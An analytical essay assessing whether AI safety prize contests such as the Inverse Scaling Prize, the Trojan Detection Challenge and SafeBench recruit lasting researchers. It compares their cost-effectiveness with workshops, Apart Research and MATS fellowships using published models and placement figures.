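The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Its organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023), held two rounds so that entrants could get reviewers' comments and try again. They received 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second. According to the prize announcement, just over 80 of these were different, which suggests that fewer than 20 of the first 50 were improved and resubmitted. The organisers had offered up to $250,000 but gave only the smallest prizes, of $5,000 each, because no entry met the standard for the larger ones. They also made the winners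 co-authors of the paper, which may be worth more than $5,000 to someone who wants a research career.

There is no public follow-up of the 118 submissions to the AI Alignment Awards, so it is unclear how many entrants stayed in AI safety. The contest tried to get more people, not mainly established researchers, thinking about how to stop an AI from learning a different goal from the one its trainers intended and how to build one that lets people switch it off. One entrant commented under the results that the contest "forced me to read more" about the subject. Elliott Thornley, who won the largest prize, $16,000, planned to keep investigating how to build an AI that can be switched off, but a plan announced in a contest entry is weak evidence of a career in the field.

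Open Philanthropy, a large funder, held its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest to find arguments that might change its own views about AI risk, not to recruit people. It received 135 submissions. Such a contest could succeed even if none of its entrants went on to work in AI safety.

### How many winners were new?

Among these contests, only the AI Alignment Prize's participants discussed this question in public. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *From Announcement* that they were delighted by the first round's entries. A year later, the number of entries had fallen by three quarters, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement* that they were ending the prize because participation had dropped from round to round.

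One commenter looked through the prize's 16 awards and found that every winner either worked on AI alignment full time or had enough financial support to do so for the contest. Another had thought the winning entries were too polished to compete with, and a third felt that the prize was paying for work that would have happened anyway. These are a few readers' opinions, but they would explain why the newcomers stopped entering while established researchers kept winning.

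One winner partly disagreed. He had been doing research on molecules and taking courses, and had developed his idea in his spare time, over five to ten hours a week. He had also used the idea to apply to an AI safety research centre, so he was trying to enter the field before he won. Another participant would probably not have written an essay about their research plans, or not so soon, without the prize. By the end of the discussion, one of the organisers had concluded that the money would do more good bringing people into the field, and that "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes".

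SafeBench, a prize for new tests of AI safety, mostly rewarded finished research. Its first prizes of $50,000 went to large or well-established groups. One winning test, Cybench, has 27 authors, including senior professors at Stanford. Government institutes and Anthropic had already used it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced the result. Another, AgentDojo, had already appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, according to Invariant Labs, the company that helped develop it. Winning can't have brought these people into the subject, though the prospect of winning may have encouraged some groups to choose it. One of the $20,000 prizes, however, went to Igor Ivanov, the sole author of a test on laboratory protocols.

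Insiders also won the prizes meant for a wider public. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first batch of Eliciting Latent Knowledge proposals and shared another $5,000. He had already co-written a widely used test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 had he not been on the organiser's board. One of the seven AI Alignment Awards went to a team that included Ethan Perez, who had organised the Inverse Scaling Prize and was an adviser to the awards, so only his three teammates took the money. Two of them, Sam Ringer and Kamile Lukosiute, had been volunteer reviewers for the Inverse Scaling Prize. Both had a continuing role in the field's contests, but as members of an existing circle.

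A few winners can be traced to later work after a contest. Jan Betley received an honourable mention in the AI Alignment Awards in 2023, and two years later he won a SafeBench prize with eight co-authors, according to the Center for AI Safety. Tomasz Korbak, a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, published a paper with two of its organisers on training language models in February 2023, four months after the contest closed. The paper must have taken months to write, so they may well have been working together before he won.

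Only Betley seems to appear twice among the roughly 110 winners named for the first batch of Eliciting Latent Knowledge proposals, the Inverse Scaling Prize, the AI Alignment Awards and SafeBench. By that measure retention is below 1%, but it is a poor measure because it misses winners who went straight into research jobs and people who entered again without winning. Hilton appears only once but published another AI safety paper later in 2022. A few winners would be impossible to trace, such as one from the Eliciting Latent Knowledge batch known only as P and one from the Inverse Scaling Prize known only as The Floating Droid.

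### Contests at conferences

In the Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, teams had to tell whether someone had planted hidden behaviour in an AI model. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 (36%) made at least one submission, and those 70 made about 17 each (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*).

Seven teams took all 15 top-three places in the contest's five tracks. Some were specialists, such as PurdueRutgers, which built on two detection methods that researchers at those universities had published in 2021 and 2022. But a team from Exness, a trading company, won the main detection track and came third in three others. A technical contest can therefore attract able people from outside the field, because a score doesn't depend on knowing the field's literature or people.

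It is much less clear whether the outsiders stayed. The organisers made members of the winning teams co-authors of their report, so some competitors got at least one publication on the subject. Pavel Pleskov, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote a separate paper on hidden behaviour that is hard to detect. But the organisers used that paper's methods to build the contest, so the paper can't be a result of entering it.

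The challenge returned in 2023. These are the numbers of participants that CodaLab, the website that hosted it, lists for each track:

| 2022 | Participants | 2023 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 175 | Detection, smaller model | 188 |
| Predicting the planted behaviour's target | 72 | Detection, larger model | 121 |
| Locating the trigger | 53 | Red teaming, smaller model | 179 |
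| Making hidden behaviour harder to detect | 66 | Red teaming, larger model | 128 |

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. The same people could enter several tracks, so adding up the columns would count many of them twice. The largest track was about the same size in both years, but this doesn't show that the same people returned. The 2022 contest used fairly small models that classify images, while NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes a contest about large language models. The change kept the challenge close to AI safety researchers' work, but it may also have replaced some of the first year's entrants with people who knew language models. Neither the organisers' report nor the CodaLab listing gives the number of teams that took part in both years, though anyone with the two final leaderboards could compare the names.

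Different organisers ran a smaller contest on the same subject at a 2024 conference on secure machine learning. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) records 12 valid submissions and $7,000 in prizes, plus free computing time and money for the winners to travel to the conference. Researchers from EPFL, a Swiss university with an established machine-learning group, won first place. Kryštof Mitka of the University of Twente, who entered alone, came second. The first-, second- and third-place winners all became co-authors of the report.

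None of the 12 teams shared a name with any of the seven top teams from 2022, although the same people may have entered under a new name. The winners of both contests put their real names on the reports, so a researcher could check whether they kept publishing about AI safety.

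## Is a contest good value for AI safety beside a workshop or a fellowship?

A contest's value for AI safety depends mainly on how many entrants it brings into the field who would otherwise have worked on something else, and nobody has measured that. In an early model from the Center for AI Safety, a contest was better value than paying a scientist directly but much worse value than a workshop. A rough calculation from Apart's own figures gives about $38,000 per placement, close to the equivalent figure for the fellowship programme MATS.

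### Counting research in adjusted years

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares a contest, a workshop and a social event held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It measures all three in quality-adjusted research years. Each unit is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as useful to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). A year spent on a topic ten times as useful counts as ten units, and a year of an engineer's work counts as a tenth of a unit.

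To estimate what one participant will produce, the modellers multiply the time spent on research by the type of researcher, ability, usefulness of the topic, productivity, the chance of still working in AI, and a discount for work done later. They add up the results for each moment of the next 60 years and subtract what the same person would have produced without the programme. The programme's score is the total for all participants divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

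In a simple example from the Center, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 average scientists whose work is of no use to safety, and gives each a 1% chance of spending the next 60 years on adversarial robustness. The expected benefit is 0.6 units per person and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge in four steps

The modellers put the cost of the Trojan Detection Challenge at $65,000, including $50,000 in prize money, and built their estimate in four stages.

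| What the estimate includes | Units | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of entrants | 120 | 1,800 |
| Type of researcher | 45 | 690 |
| Ability and topic | 360 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and discounting | 26 | 390 |

The first figure is based on the same 0.6 units per person as the simple example. At about $300 per entrant, the budget covers a little over 200 people.

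In the second stage, a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. After graduation, PhD students count as 0.67 of a scientist each, because some will become professors. The contest attracted many engineers, so its score fell by more than 60%.

In the third stage, only the research topic affects the result, because the modellers gave every entrant average ability. They rated research on trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model) ten times as useful as research on adversarial robustness. Leaving engineers aside, they assumed that half of the entrants' research was already on trojans and the other half was on topics a tenth as useful as adversarial robustness, which gives an average usefulness of 5.05. After the contest, the average rises to 5.15. This increase of 0.1 is ten times the increase of 0.01 in the simple example.

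The last stage mostly reflects a preference for early research. The Center values research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today, because it thinks one more person matters more in a field of 3 than in a field of 300. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about 4.5 years of work done today.

### A workshop, a social event and a salary

The Center for AI Safety also published scores for programmes for students. The table includes one of these, which pays undergraduates to do safety research.

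| Programme | Cost | Units | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event scores so well because it cost about $15 per person and attracted many professors. The modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. They still assumed that the event changed the usefulness of people's later research about half as much as the contest did, although contest entrants had to work on a safety problem. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's post went through the code and was surprised to calculate a benefit of about 0.5 units per attendee. That is half a year of a scientist's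 work, which is a lot to gain from one party. The event would also be hard to repeat at scale, since a million dollars would pay for about 190 of them and few conferences are like NeurIPS.

The workshop was partly a contest too, because $100,000 of its budget was for awards. Some awards went to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers. The modellers estimate that a workshop with $75,000 less in awards would still have produced 250 of the 360 units. The last $75,000 therefore adds 110 units, or about 1,500 per million dollars, which is less than half the workshop's average. If that is right, organisers should offer smaller prizes.

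Paying a scientist looks poor value partly because the modellers assumed that the benefit ends with the funding, while a contest affects the rest of people's careers. They imagined a scientist ten times as able as the average researcher moving from a useless topic to trojans, which is worth 100 units a year before discounting. If the scientist stayed on trojans for two more years at someone else's expense, the score would rise from 170 to about 410 and overtake the contest.

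The contest's small lead over undergraduate stipends is also sensitive to the discount rate. Students do most of their research years later, so a slightly lower rate would probably put the stipends ahead.

### An assumed shift of 2%

Nearly all of the contest's 390 units per million dollars come from research that people do after it ends. The Center assumed that 2% of the later research by scientists, professors and PhD students would shift to trojans. But the increase from 5.05 to 5.15 matches a shift of only 1% of their research, which is 2% of the half that was not already on trojans. With little more than 200 entrants, that equals at most about two people switching to trojans permanently.

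Nobody identified these people. The modellers asked people who had worked on such programmes to estimate what participants did before and after them, then adjusted the answers to be consistent. They say most of their assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". Another reader asked why the people consulted believed these numbers, and thought the results were of little use to anyone who didn't share those people's intuitions.

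If the shift were 1% instead of 2%, the contest would score about 195. At 0.9% it would score the same as paying a scientist, and at 0.1% it would score about 20, below even the PhD student. The effect could be zero if the entrants who later worked on trojans had already planned to.

The choice of topic could matter even more. The Center also scored a hypothetical $50,000 prize for research on making AI systems averse to power, which it considers 100 times as useful as research on adversarial robustness. That prize scored 9,900, again with an assumed shift of 2%. The modellers accept that switching between two plausible views about which research is useful could change a result more than a thousandfold.

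The modellers call their work a starting point for discussion and warn against concluding that low-scoring programmes are not worth running. The unit also gives no value to people who go into policy. The Center had an interest in the results because it gave out the workshop's awards, and Dan Hendrycks, who advised the modellers, co-wrote Mazeika and colleagues' report on the contest. But the Center published its code and assumptions, so anyone can replace the 2%. It recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

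### What one placement costs at Apart

Cost per placement is a simpler measure because it doesn't require judging which research is useful. In late 2025, Apart Research reported average costs for its recent programmes and the total number of people it had supported and placed.

| | Number | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 45 | $12,500 | $562,500 |
| Studio places | 45 | $1,000 | $45,000 |
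| Fellowships | 105 | $5,000 | $525,000 |
| All | | | $1,132,500 |

Dividing the total by 30 placements gives $37,750, or about $38,000 each.

This estimate applies recent costs to Apart's whole history. Its 45 hackathons averaged about 110 participants, while the $12,500 is for an event with more than 300, so the early ones may have cost less. But the estimate also leaves out the free computing time that Apart's partners provide, worth more than $1,000 per Studio place and $5,000 per fellowship. Including it would raise the cost to at least $57,000 per placement.

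The calculation also assumes that Apart caused every placement. If half of the 30 people would have found similar positions anyway, the cost of each additional person in the field would be about $75,500. If only five would not have found such positions without Apart, it would be $226,500. Any placements that Apart did not record would lower these figures.

In a comment on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which evaluated another programme for newcomers, Holton converted a cost per new researcher into the Center's units. Holton assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten units, which gives 333 units per million dollars. At ten units per researcher, Apart produces about 265 units per million dollars, compared with 390 for the trojan contest. But ten units is generous. With the Center's discount rate, a 60-year career of average research on adversarial robustness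 is worth about 4.5 units, so to produce ten, the typical recruit would have to be more than twice as able as average or work on something more than twice as useful.

### What one placement costs at MATS

MATS is a full-time fellowship that pairs people with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. For its summer 2026 programme, it received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers.

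In an older funding appeal, MATS estimated that each fellow cost about $35,000, not counting staff time. The cost is probably higher now. For its ten-week programme in autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 in total before housing, meals, travel and staff. Open Philanthropy also recommended grants of $2.3 million just for the research projects of the winter 2024–25 fellows.

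MATS's outcome data look excellent but come largely from alumni who chose to answer surveys. The latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows MATS had supported by the time it advertised the summer 2026 programme. The survey's table implies that about 95% of the 106 people it covers worked at an AI safety organisation, but the summary below it gives 50–80% or more. MATS says that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound.

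An earlier survey shows how much non-respondents could affect the result. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 46% of alumni from the first four programmes responded, and 78% of those were doing alignment research. If none of the non-respondents were, the share among all alumni would be only 36%.

That is surely too pessimistic. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked up more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including those run by MATS and Apart, and found that about 80% were still in AI safety. This method doesn't depend on who answers a survey, but the author calls the result preliminary, and the sample includes current fellows, who are in the field by definition. In MATS's own review of a spring 2024 extension programme, only 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety five months afterwards, and 17% had no job. A third were doing independent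 research, which may not have been funded.

If 80% of fellows end up in the field, $35,000 per fellow becomes about $44,000 per placement.

| Assumption | Apart | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| All known or estimated placements count | $38,000 | $44,000 |
| Half would have happened anyway | $75,500 | $87,500 |
| Nobody who ignored the 2024 survey is in the field | – | $97,000 |

The gap between Apart's $38,000 and MATS's $44,000 is far too small to show that Apart is better value. Half of Apart's cost is for hackathons, which it uses to find fellows, while MATS's figure leaves out the staff time spent choosing among applicants. MATS's fellows may also have been closer to a career in the field when they applied, in which case more of them would have entered it without help.

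Placements also vary in value, which a count of them doesn't measure. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, but a founder who hires ten people still counts as one placement. In the 2024 MATS survey, three alumni described their work as making AI more capable, including two on the team that does the initial training of Anthropic's models. People disagree about whether someone in that position makes AI safer.

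### Does a contest compete with a fellowship or supply it?

Apart uses its hackathons as the entrance test for its fellowship. Cutting the hackathons would save half the money, but Apart would need another way to choose its fellows. Most placements probably depended on both programs, so it makes little sense to ask which is more cost-effective.

Contests and fellowships compete for money when one of them is full. Apart says its hackathons could take two or three times as many people for little extra cost, but its later stages are already full, so more entrants would mostly lead to more rejections. The $12,500 for one more hackathon could instead pay for two and a half Apart fellowships or about a third of a place at MATS.

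MATS doesn't need contests to fill its places either, since it turns away about 17 of every 18 applicants. A contest that sends it another 20 good candidates may change who gets in but not how many. The field would gain more if MATS expanded to take them, and it is expanding by moving to three programmes a year.

A contest could help applicants from other fields most. For technical research, MATS bases 50% of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. It multiplies the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.6 if distant. A physicist whose experience counts as distant and who would otherwise score 8 out of 10 on everything ends up with 6.4, while an equally good applicant with directly relevant experience gets 8. If MATS counted the physicist's experience as adjacent because of a contest project,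 the score would rise to 7.4. MATS doesn't specify whether a weekend's work would be enough, but a project developed into a paper might well be.

A fellowship also offers benefits that a contest usually can't. In the latest MATS alumni survey, 32 people credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A contest can add a line to a CV for much less money, but its judges rarely know an entrant well enough to write a reference.

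Contests have the advantage when mentors are scarce or when people can't take three months off. MATS needs about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Apart can start a hackathon on a new subject within weeks, and someone with a job can enter one over a weekend to find out whether they like the work.

Each programme also looks like better value than it is when people go through several. If someone enters an Apart hackathon, completes Apart's fellowship, then attends MATS and gets a job, both organisations can count the placement, and a funder who paid for both and added up their placements would count that person twice. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that more than 10% of fellows had gone on to another fellowship.

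There seem to be no published figures on how many MATS fellows had entered a contest first. MATS could find out by adding a question to its application form. With 2,200 applicants at a time, it would soon know how many had entered a contest and how often those applicants get in. It could also ask what they were working on before the contest, to learn whether contests had brought them to AI safety.
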